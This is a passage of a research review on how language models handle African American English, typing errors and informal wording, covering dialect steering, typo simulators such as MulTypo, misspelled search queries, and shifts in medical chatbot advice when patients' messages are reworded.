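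Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a macro F1 (the average F1 over the five features) of 0.91 when it could reason before answering and had written its own detection instructions. Without reasoning, it reached 0.69, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.65. The models missed few real cases but often reported features that were not there.

In the second task, the models wrote the sixth turn. The prompt did not mention dialect and gave only a short summary of what the speaker should say. Each model wrote 50 versions of the turn for each segment, and a separate classifier searched them for the same five features. It found at least one in 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, 7.1% of Gemini's without reasoning and 5.0% of Gemini's with reasoning. The figure for the real speakers was 14%.

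The model that best detected AAE used it least, so a model's ability to recognise a dialect does not reliably predict whether it will use that dialect. The size of the difference from real speakers is uncertain, because the 14% comes from only 100 turns. A language model also drafted the summaries, and the published example is in standard English, which may have encouraged the models to write that way.

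The test asked models to speak for a person in the transcript, not to reply to that person. Many users may not want a chatbot to answer in AAE, and De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which telling a model to match the user's dialect increased stereotyping. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should at least be able to choose a reply in their own dialect.

### Silent correction and activation steering

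A preference for SAE matters more when a model completes or edits someone's writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested for this preference by giving six open models the beginning of a text and asking them to choose between an SAE and an AAE continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

Over the whole set, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation after AAE text 59.9% of the time. Gemma-3, an exception, chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time. The models still responded to context. In a later test, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation for 39.3% of AAE texts but only 10.9% of SAE texts. The word "correct" in the title overstates the result, because the experiment included no editing task. The results show a tendency that could lead a writing assistant to replace a user's dialect, but they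 don't measure how often this happens.

The proposed remedy is activation steering, the method that also made sentiment labels more consistent between the two dialects. To choose where to intervene, the researchers added random noise to the model's representation of AAE words and then restored the original values at one layer at a time. They selected the four layers where this did most to move the model towards a matching continuation. At each of these layers, the change to the internal values $h_l$ is

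$$h_l' = h_l + \beta\,w_l\,\hat{v}_l$$

Here $\hat{v}_l$ is the direction of the average difference between the two dialects, the weight $w_l$ is larger for layers that had more influence in the noise test, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength.

After AAE text, steering made the models choose an AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often, though they still chose SAE in 34% to 50% of cases. Their choices after SAE text changed by less than 3 points. Without knowing which model was steered, three AAE speakers compared continuations the models had written freely. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They also found the steered text less exaggerated.

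The judges belonged to the research team, so an independent evaluation would be useful. The researchers also found that steering did little harm to scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, but they did not report whether it improved answers to questions in AAE. A model can get better at continuing AAE text without getting better at solving problems written in AAE.

### Judgements about the writer

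A model may also draw conclusions about a person from dialect alone. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in AAE or SAE and asked about the writer, a technique called matched-guise probing. The models' judgements of personality, employability and criminality changed with the dialect. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, this prejudice persisted in models trained to follow instructions, even after their overt racial bias had decreased.

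Those results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 show that dialect still affects newer models. However, these tests measure continuations, feature detection and sentiment rather than decisions about people, so they do not show whether newer models still have the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. Equal accuracy on AAE and SAE questions would not show that the prejudice is gone, since a model could solve a mathematics problem correctly and still make a worse assumption about someone who asked it in AAE.

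### Translating dialect before answering

If a model answers SAE questions more accurately, translating AAE questions into SAE first might help. Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. Scores generally improved for both varieties, but models still scored lower on AAE questions with this step than on SAE questions without it. The longer output also costs more to produce.

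Translation can raise average accuracy even if it often changes the meaning. Let $p$ be the share of questions translated faithfully, $a_S$ the model's accuracy in SAE, and $e$ its accuracy on mistranslated questions. Accuracy after translation is then

$$A = p\,a_S + (1-p)\,e$$

GPT-4o scored 83.2% on ReDial's SAE questions and 71.6% on the AAE ones. If it still answered 20% of mistranslated questions correctly, translating the AAE questions into SAE would raise its score as long as more than about 82% of the translations were faithful. The average score could therefore improve even if almost one in five users got an answer to a different question from the one they asked.

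AAE grammar makes some of these errors likely. "She be working" describes a habit, while "she working" describes the present moment. A program that translates both as "she is working" removes the difference, and a model that sees only the translation cannot recover it. ReDial includes the sentence "He don't take no breaks". If a program treats its two negatives as cancelling out, it reverses the meaning.

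A faithful translation can still lose the writer's voice. This matters little in a question about the cost of a school trip, but the wording of a personal message or a story is part of what the user wants to keep. Research cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that Black users considered such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. A system that translates a question internally should therefore keep the original, check the translation against it, and leave the user's text in dialect unless the user asks for a change.

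## Typing errors in chatbot prompts and search queries

Someone who types "waht is the capital of peru" meant to write "what", so correcting the typo, unlike rewriting dialect, restores the intended word. The usefulness of correcting typos depends on how often people make them and how much they affect the answer. Most experiments measure that effect at error rates well above those in real messages.

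### How often users mistype

In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and found spelling errors in 9% of the messages that users typed. The main group was 96 English-speaking adults from Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States. The researchers examined a random 10% of the queries from the first three months, probably about 360 typed messages. A sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points if the messages were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because 6% of the users sent 80% of the queries.

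The 9% is a share of messages, while most experiments set a share of words. If each word has a probability $q$ of containing an error, independently of the others, the share of $n$-word messages with at least one error is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

A share of 9% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.9% for ten-word messages, or about one word in a hundred, and 1.9% for five-word messages. The Reddit comments in MTNT had a similar rate, about two errors per 100 words. Phone keyboards correct many slips before the user sends a message, but they sometimes insert the wrong word, and a count of spelling errors misses these wrong words.

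By contrast, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) told a language model playing a careless typist to misspell "roughly 1 in 5 words". That is about 20 times the estimated rate per word for WaLLM's users, and it would put an error in 89% of ten-word messages. The careless typist was one of several personas in the experiment, and the researchers did not present it as a typical user.

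### Whether simulated users make human errors

Developers increasingly train and test chatbots with user simulators, which are language models that play the user. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven simulators with real people. They took about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and had each simulator pursue the same tasks. A grammar checker then counted possible errors in the users' messages. In the table, a "specific" persona is one that fits the task, such as a person newly diagnosed with diabetes.

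| User | Error rate | Words per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9.17 | 150 |
| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 10.77 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 9.91 | 659 |
| GPT-5.2, specific persona | 6.52 | 2,102 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 2.06 | 418 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific persona | 2.95 | 524 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 2.00 | 309 |
| Gemma 3, specific persona | 1.98 | 412 |

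The published table gives no unit for the error rate, and the checker also flags grammar errors, so the 9.17 for real people can't be compared with WaLLM's 9%. If the figures are errors per conversation, the prompted models made even fewer errors per word relative to real people, because they wrote two to fourteen times as much.

The GPT and Gemma models were told in their prompt that people make typos and find typing an effort, but also told not to overdo it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 still made errors at less than a third of the human rate. GPT-5.2 came close to the human rate with a generic persona, but it may not have made the same kinds of mistakes. UserLM best matched how errors varied between conversations, but it had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations.

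Language models make fewer spelling errors than people even when nobody asks them to imitate a user. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents chatted in shared rooms, and the people made about twice as many spelling errors. One model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, came close to the human rate.

Adding simulated typos does not necessarily make a user simulator more useful for training. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and compared them on tasks from real WildChat users. The copy trained with varied personas, including a careless typist, beat the copy trained with only a default persona in 51.0% of comparisons, not a significant difference. A copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages beat the varied-persona copy in 58.5%. The simulators differed in much more than spelling, so the result supports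 using real messages but does not show how much real typos contributed.

Simulated users with realistic spelling would still differ from real users in other ways. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined failed conversations with AI agents, 45 involving simulated users and 45 involving people. The user caused 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% of those with people. The paper attributes the difference to ambiguity, misunderstandings and users who only partly followed instructions.

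### How MulTypo imitates typing slips

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MulTypo, a program that simulates typing errors in 12 languages, based on each language's keyboard layout and research on how people type.

The user sets a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words to decide how many errors to insert. It then chooses a word, favouring longer ones:

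$$P(w_i)=\frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}$$

Here $|w_i|$ is the number of letters in the word. In "Colorless green ideas smell furiously", the program has a 24% chance of choosing "colorless" first and an 18% chance of choosing "green". After inserting an error in a word, it halves that word's weight, so a second error in the same word is possible but less likely.

MulTypo never changes the first letter of a word and favours positions towards the end, because people seldom mistype the beginning. It replaces a letter, deletes one or swaps two adjacent letters with a probability of 28.25% each, and inserts an extra letter with a probability of 15.25%. A replacement letter comes from the key immediately to the left or right of the correct one. MulTypo swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, since such slips often happen when one hand gets ahead of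 the other. For example, "furiously" can become "furioulsy" because the left hand types "s" and the right hand types "l". MulTypo does not change numbers, whether written as digits or words, because doing so could change the correct answer.

At least 15 people per language judged 30 altered sentences as natural or unnatural. MulTypo altered half of the sentences, and a simpler program altered the rest using the same four operations but ignoring the keyboard. English judges found an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the simpler program's 15. MulTypo scored significantly higher in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the simpler program scored 6.6.

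The instructions probably favoured MulTypo, because they gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural ones. The judges also saw no sentences with real typing errors, so the study does not show whether they could tell MulTypo's errors from human ones. In some languages many judges were not fluent, and nine of the 15 for Georgian had only a basic knowledge of it.

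### Accuracy at different typo rates

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They altered the questions but not the instructions. The table gives scores for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. For mathematics, it also gives scores for errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and for errors from the simpler program.

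| Task and source of errors | 10% typo rate | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, MulTypo | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension, MulTypo | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Exam questions, MulTypo | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Translation, MulTypo | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics, MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Mathematics, Wikipedia edits | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
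| Mathematics, simpler program | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

In Zhao and colleagues' figures, the model scored higher with MulTypo's errors than with the Wikipedia errors in 13 of 15 comparisons across the five tasks and three rates. These results do not match their statement that the effect of MulTypo's errors generally lies between those of the other two kinds, and they suggest that MulTypo may be a mild test. The Wikipedia data also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would explain some of the gap, especially in mathematics.

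At a typo rate of 10%, losses were moderate. Averaged over all tasks and languages, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its original score, the middle one 5.7% and the largest 3.7%. OLMo showed a similar trend. In Qwen, however, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and robustness either. In one of its reasoning tests, Phi-4 lost the most accuracy, while some much smaller models improved slightly.

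Putting solved examples in the prompt did not make the models less sensitive to typos. Zhao and colleagues tried zero, one, three and five examples. Gemma and Qwen scored higher with up to three examples, but the difference between their scores on clean and altered questions stayed about the same. Training models to follow instructions also raised scores on clean text but did not reduce sensitivity to typos.

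The effect varied by language. At the 10% rate, Gemma's average score rose by 2.0% in English but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Qwen's fell by 17.5% in Bengali. Qwen's score fell less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English, although Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently the most robust language. The mix of tasks also differed between languages. Bengali, for instance, was missing from the sentence-comparison task, which typos affected least.

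MulTypo models only physical keyboards, not touchscreens or autocorrect, and it does not cover languages such as Chinese, in which people usually type sounds and then select characters. Its results may therefore not apply well to messages typed on phones, like those in WaLLM.

### Misspelled search queries

A search query is short, so one typo can alter the most informative word in it. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers best match the query's. A misspelling changes the query's numbers, so the retriever can return the wrong passages.

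Researchers had few real misspelled queries to study. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) found no large dataset of them, so it simulated typos using random edits, neighbouring-key substitutions and a dictionary of common misspellings. The same year, Zhuang and Zuccon created a small dataset called DL-Typo. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes it as 60 real queries with typos, each paired with a version corrected by hand.

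DL-Typo allows a paired test in which both the misspelling and its position come from users, unlike MulTypo or the Wikipedia error tables. But every query in it contains a typo, so it can't be used to measure how often people mistype. It also has only 60 queries, so small differences between retrievers may be due to chance.

Zhuang and Zuccon proposed a training method called self-teaching, which *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) compares with others on DL-Typo. The retriever learns to find the right passage and to rank passages for a misspelled query much as it does for the clean one. In simplified form, training minimises

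$$L=-\log P(p^+\mid q)+\sum_p P(p\mid q)\log\frac{P(p\mid q)}{P(p\mid q')}$$

Here $q$ is the clean query, $q'$ the misspelled one, $p^+$ the relevant passage, and $P(p\mid q)$ the probability that the retriever gives passage $p$ for query $q$. The second term is zero when both queries produce the same probabilities.

Some chatbots search for documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A typo can affect such a system twice, first by changing which documents it finds and then by making the question harder to read. *QE-RAG* (2025) simulated keyboard slips, look-alike characters and spelling mistakes in questions from six datasets. These errors lowered performance, even for existing methods that rewrite the query or search repeatedly.

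*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems that adjust how much they search based on the difficulty of the question. Spelling errors consistently lowered their accuracy. Accuracy also fell on most datasets when people reworded the questions, but turning a question into a command or a statement had little effect.

### Models of 2026 and realistic error rates

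Newer and stronger models also lose accuracy when many words contain errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on reading comprehension, practical knowledge, choosing how a text continues, and school mathematics. They altered 5% to 30% of the words by one character each. The table shows average accuracy over the four tasks with 10% of the words altered.

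| Model | Clean text | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos. Keyboard typos lowered its score by 14.7 percentage points with reasoning and 9.3 without. Inserting filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the smaller models, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the losses.

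Some of the lost accuracy in mathematics may come from typos that changed the problem itself. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers accounted for most of the failures there. Their rules for altering text do not mention an exemption for digits, as MulTypo's do. If a swap turned 48 into 84, a model that solved the new problem correctly would still be marked wrong.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. When 10% of the words in mathematics problems had keyboard typos, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 51.8% in the main experiment, from 69.4% to 64.2% in a test on 500 problems, and from 80% to 42% in a test on 100. Small samples can explain some of this variation but probably not all of it.

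Even the lowest rate in the study, 5% of words, is several times the estimate from WaLLM. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which looks at how chatbots might serve people without a lawyer, put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. All three models it tested became worse at legal reasoning. Very few people make typos that often, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

If a share $s$ of messages contains typos and accuracy on those messages falls by $d$ percentage points, average accuracy falls by $s\,d$ points. If $s$ is WaLLM's 9% and $d$ is GPT-5.4's accuracy loss from keyboard typos, the average loss in ordinary use would be roughly 0.8 points without reasoning and 1.3 points with it. These figures are probably too high, because the experiment put about five typos in a 50-word mathematics problem, while many real messages with typos probably have only one or two.

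Realistic typing errors therefore seem to reduce average accuracy only slightly, but the loss is probably uneven across users. People who type on an unfamiliar keyboard, write in a second language or have dyslexia may make errors in most of their messages, so accuracy could fall much more for them than the average suggests.

### Spelling correction and rewriting the prompt

A spelling corrector can do more harm than good if it changes too many correct words. Let $e$ be the share of words that contain an error, $r$ the share of those errors that the corrector repairs, and $f$ the share of correct words that it wrongly changes. The share of wrong words after correction is

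$$e' = e(1-r)+(1-e)f$$

A corrector that repairs 80% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct words would reduce the share of wrong words from 20% to 4.8% in a text full of typos, but raise it from 1% to about 1.2% in a text with few. A test with unrealistically many typos can therefore make a corrector look useful even though it would make ordinary messages slightly worse. Peters and Martins saw a similar effect when they corrected Reddit comments before translation.

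New and specialised words are a common source of wrong corrections. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) notes that spelling checkers often flag "agentic", a word that recently became popular in discussions of AI. Replacing such a word in a query could remove the subject of the search. *QE-RAG* reports better results with a corrector that also uses retrieved documents, which can show that an unfamiliar word is correct.

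Another option is to ask the model to repair the prompt before answering, but Zhu and colleagues found that neither this, nor a spelling checker, nor repairs by a stronger model consistently restored accuracy. They suggest that the unusual tokens in a misspelled word cause two linked problems, giving the model the wrong content and attracting too much of its attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the text.

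To test this, they copied parts of the model's processing of the clean text into its processing of the altered text. They measured how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{restored}}-A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{altered}}}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the tokens' content recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both content and attention recovered 71%. Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy. The pattern was less clear in other models, and each test used only 100 problems. The method needs the clean text, so it helps explain the failures, but a chatbot couldn't use it to fix them.

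### Step-by-step reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also found that telling models to reason step by step did not consistently restore accuracy, but *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) calls step-by-step reasoning the strongest remedy. Korean writing combines letters called jamo into syllable blocks, so one mistyped letter can change a whole block.

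The Korean results conflict less with those of Zhu and colleagues than they seem to. Without step-by-step reasoning, a model with 2.4 billion parameters scored 31.5% on clean questions and 24.2% on questions with swapped letters. With reasoning, it scored 36.5% and 28.5%. Reasoning improved both scores by similar amounts but did not make the model less sensitive to typos, as the gap between the scores grew slightly, from 7.3 to 8.0 points.

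The Korean study also tested a method that uses less computation, applying step-by-step reasoning only to questions that a detector flags as needing it. With this method, the same model scored 31.9% on clean questions and 28.3% on those with swapped letters. The gap was smaller, mainly because few clean questions benefited from reasoning. Reasoning on every question would still give users more correct answers.

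### Training on typos and reading bytes

Training on altered text has worked best in search. Self-teaching and *QE-RAG* both train the retriever on misspelled queries, and *QE-RAG* reports that this made retrieval more robust. For chatbots, the evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handled MulTypo's errors better than random errors because their training text already contained similar human typos. If so, adding more typos of this kind to the training data might help, but the study did not train a model to test this.

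Another approach is to change how a model splits words into tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos, while those that use smaller pieces split a misspelled word more consistently.

A model can also do without a fixed list of tokens. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) presents a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. When choosing the right continuation of altered text, it scored eight percentage points higher on average than a token-based model trained on the same data. It also beat Llama 3.1, which was trained on much more data. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) combines the characters of each word into a single representation, which the main model then processes. At sizes up to 7 billion parameters, these models matched ordinary ones on standard tasks and were significantly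 more robust to altered text.

Such designs usually require training a new model, although *Byte Latent Transformer* also describes a way to convert an existing one. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the usual tokenizer but gives tokens with similar spellings similar representations. Across 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, typos affected a model built this way less than a standard one. The model had only 124 million parameters, and the typo test covered a single training run, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to a large chatbot.

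## Typos and informal style in patients' messages to medical language models

A medical chatbot should give the same advice to a patient who writes "my chest hurts" as to one who writes "My chest hurts." In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this by altering patients' messages in nine ways that should not matter medically. The models' advice changed more often after these alterations than when the researchers repeated the original message. However, software made the alterations rather than patients. Typos alone also had little measurable effect on whether a model switched to telling patients to look after themselves at home.

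### Nine changes and the patients they represent

Two of the nine changes concern gender. One swaps the patient's gender to study how models treat women, and the other removes it to represent non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns.

Another two perturbations alter the tone. One uses "uncertain" language, such as "maybe" and "I think", to represent patients with health anxiety. The other uses "colourful" language, such as "wow" and "really", to represent patients who express themselves dramatically. For the study's message "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days", the colourful version begins with "Oh god" and the uncertain version with "I think".

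The other five affect typing and layout: typos, extra white space, exclamation marks in place of full stops, all lower case and all upper case. Gourabathina and colleagues used such changes to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology. Software that handles patients' messages can also introduce formatting errors.

A small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages to change gender and tone, and simple rules made the other changes. The typo rule inserted or replaced letters at a random 3% of the positions in a text. This puts an error in about one five-letter word in seven, compared with an estimated one word in a hundred for WaLLM's users on WhatsApp.

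Changing the tone also made colourful messages 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and it may have changed what some messages meant. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" may seem unsure whether there is a rash, which a doctor could reasonably take into account.

### Three decisions from each answer

The researchers used two sets of patients' questions. OncQA contains GPT-4's summaries of cancer patients' records, each with a message from the patient. The other set contains posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. The researchers removed cases and posts about conditions that mainly affect one sex, such as prostate cancer, which left 61 OncQA cases and 147 Reddit posts.

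They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised for medicine. Each model answered every message three times in the role of a doctor. Llama-3-8B then read the answers and extracted three yes-or-no decisions:

- whether the patient should manage the problem at home
- whether the patient should see a clinician
- whether the patient needs a test, scan, referral or similar resource

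Let $T_b$ be the decision for the original message and $T_p$ the decision for the altered one. Let $c^+$ stand for a decision that gives the patient more care and $c^-$ for one that gives less. The treatment shift rate counts all changed decisions, and the reduced care rate counts only changes towards less care:

$$\text{TSR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[T_b^{(i)}\neq T_p^{(i)}\bigr]\qquad \text{RCR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[T_b^{(i)}=c^+,\;T_p^{(i)}=c^-\bigr]$$

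A third measure, the reduced care errors rate, counts the changes towards less care that were wrong according to a clinician. Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

The models ran with some randomness, so they sometimes gave different advice for the same message. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore took the rate at which decisions changed after an alteration and subtracted the rate at which they changed between repeated answers to the original message. If decisions changed in 17% of cases after an alteration and in 10% on repetition, the reported effect would be 7 percentage points.

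### How often the advice changed

The table shows these effects, in percentage points, for the decision on managing at home, averaged over both datasets and all four models.

| Change to the message | Decision changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
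| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect on all three measures. Typos changed the decision about as often as most other alterations but caused the fewest switches to managing at home, an increase of 1.0 points that was not statistically significant. Writing in lower case, which is common in casual messages, caused about five times as many of these switches.

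Gourabathina and colleagues report that switches to managing at home rose by about 5 points on average, and wrong switches by about 4. The nine rows average slightly less, at 3.8 and 3.6 points. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that figure matches the rate at which decisions changed in either direction, rather than only towards managing at home.

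The models also switched in the opposite direction. If both rates are shares of all cases, subtracting the switches towards more care from those towards less care gives the net shift:

$$\text{net shift}=\text{RCR}-(\text{TSR}-\text{RCR})=2\,\text{RCR}-\text{TSR}$$

Typos moved the models about 5 points towards recommending more care, while lower case moved them about 4 points towards less. Colourful language had almost no net effect. The average shift over all nine changes was also close to zero, so although the changes made the advice on this decision less stable, they did not make the models send more patients home overall.

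The evidence of reduced care is stronger for the decision on whether a patient should see a clinician. Switches from "yes" to "no" rose by an average of 3.3 points across the nine changes, while total switches rose by only 2.4. Switches from "no" to "yes" must therefore have become rarer, and the models recommended fewer visits overall.

The researchers found that overall accuracy did not change, because wrong decisions in one direction can offset corrections in the other. They therefore argue that accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Telling someone with a serious illness not to see a doctor usually does more harm than sending a healthy person to a clinic.

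The ranking of the nine changes is less certain than the table suggests. In a second experiment, where the researchers set the models to give the same answer each time, swapping gender had the largest effect and colourful language came fourth. The size of the effects in that experiment is unclear, because the paper's text treats the baseline rate of change as zero while its results table gives 24%. If 24% is correct, typos added less than one percentage point.

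### Differences between women and men

Most of the alterations changed the models' advice about seeing a clinician more for women than for men. The models also wrongly told women more often than men that they did not need to see one. Advice about managing at home changed more for men in several tests, but the models wrongly told more women to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after the software added white space.

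The women and men compared in these datasets had different illnesses and asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The gender-swap test avoids this problem by changing only the patient's gender, but gender can still be medically relevant, since some illnesses that affect both sexes are more common in one.

The researchers also removed gender from the messages and asked each model to guess it. The best model was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. Even so, the advice differed between patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. In the OncQA cases, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it had guessed was female. The difference might be bias based on an often mistaken guess. But a model might also guess gender partly from how serious a case seems, so grouping patients by guessed gender could amount to grouping them by severity.

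### Diagnosis in simulated conversations

To test the models in conversation, the researchers used 1,333 written cases, most based on questions from medical licensing exams. The models had to name the illness from the written case, a conversation of one or several questions, or a summary of a conversation. GPT-4 played the patient. The researchers left out the uncertain and colourful versions because clinicians rather than patients had written the cases.

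| Input to the model | Average loss over seven changes | Loss from typos |
|---|---|---|
| Written case | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Conversation with one question | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Conversation with several questions | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Summary of a conversation | 7.2 | 7.5 |

Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points in every format, a larger effect than they had on the advice to stay at home. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount whether a model read the written case or held a conversation, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. The task, rather than the conversation, may explain the contrast with the first experiment, because naming an illness is different from deciding whether someone should see a doctor.

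Very different alterations also caused similar losses. On written cases, swapping the patient's gender and putting the whole text in lower case each lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. The researchers interpret this as general brittleness, but something common to all the altered runs, such as how the answers were scored, may also have contributed.

### Whether human readers would change their decisions too

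All of these tests assume that the right advice stays the same when the wording changes. But if doctors also changed their advice after reading the altered messages, a model that did so would not necessarily be wrong. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same altered cases to models and to 36 medical students in the United States, whom they call "clinicians".

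The MedPerturb dataset contains 800 texts, including originals and altered versions. For each text, three students and four models answered the same three treatment questions, and no student saw two versions of the same case. MedPerturb tested changes to gender and tone, but not typos, white space or capital letters, so it does not show how people react to those.

For gender and tone, the researchers measured consistency with mutual information, which indicates how well the decision on the original text predicts the decision on the altered one:

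$$\text{MI}=\sum_{a,b\in\{0,1\}}P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the decision on the original and $b$ the decision on the altered version. The students scored significantly higher than the models on nearly all comparisons. The researchers concluded that wording and gender influenced the models more than they influenced the people.

However, mutual information also depends on how often a reader gives each answer. When asked directly, the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource. A model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes a decision would have a mutual information of only about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). A person who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes one decision in ten, equally in both directions, would score about 0.35 despite being less consistent. The result is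 therefore weak evidence that people were more consistent than the models.

The students did change their decisions when the format changed. The researchers had GPT-4 turn written cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarise the patient's answers. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and extra resources 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms, in which case the students were responding to different information and the right decision might have changed.

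The students also disagreed with each other about the same text, scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. Many cases therefore had no single answer that all competent readers would give, which makes it harder to call a changed decision an error. MIT News described follow-up work as showing that such changes to the text do not affect clinicians' accuracy, but MedPerturb compared decisions without scoring them as right or wrong.

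Even without AI, a message's style may affect who answers it. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, researchers studied 3.6 million messages that patients sent through a US hospital system's website. Clinicians personally answered 38.7% of messages that opened with the clinician's last name, compared with 25.7% of those without a greeting. This may be because patients who use a doctor's name know that doctor better. The comparison also does not show whether the medical advice differed.

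### When people write their own messages

Real users choose what to mention as well as how to write it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors and had to name relevant illnesses and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

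Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before answering. Others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or health websites. The participants wrote their own messages, but the symptoms they described came from a scenario.

| Who answered | Named a relevant illness | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
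| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People without a model chose a course of action about as well as people with access to a medically knowledgeable one. They were significantly better at naming a relevant illness, with odds 1.76 times as high.

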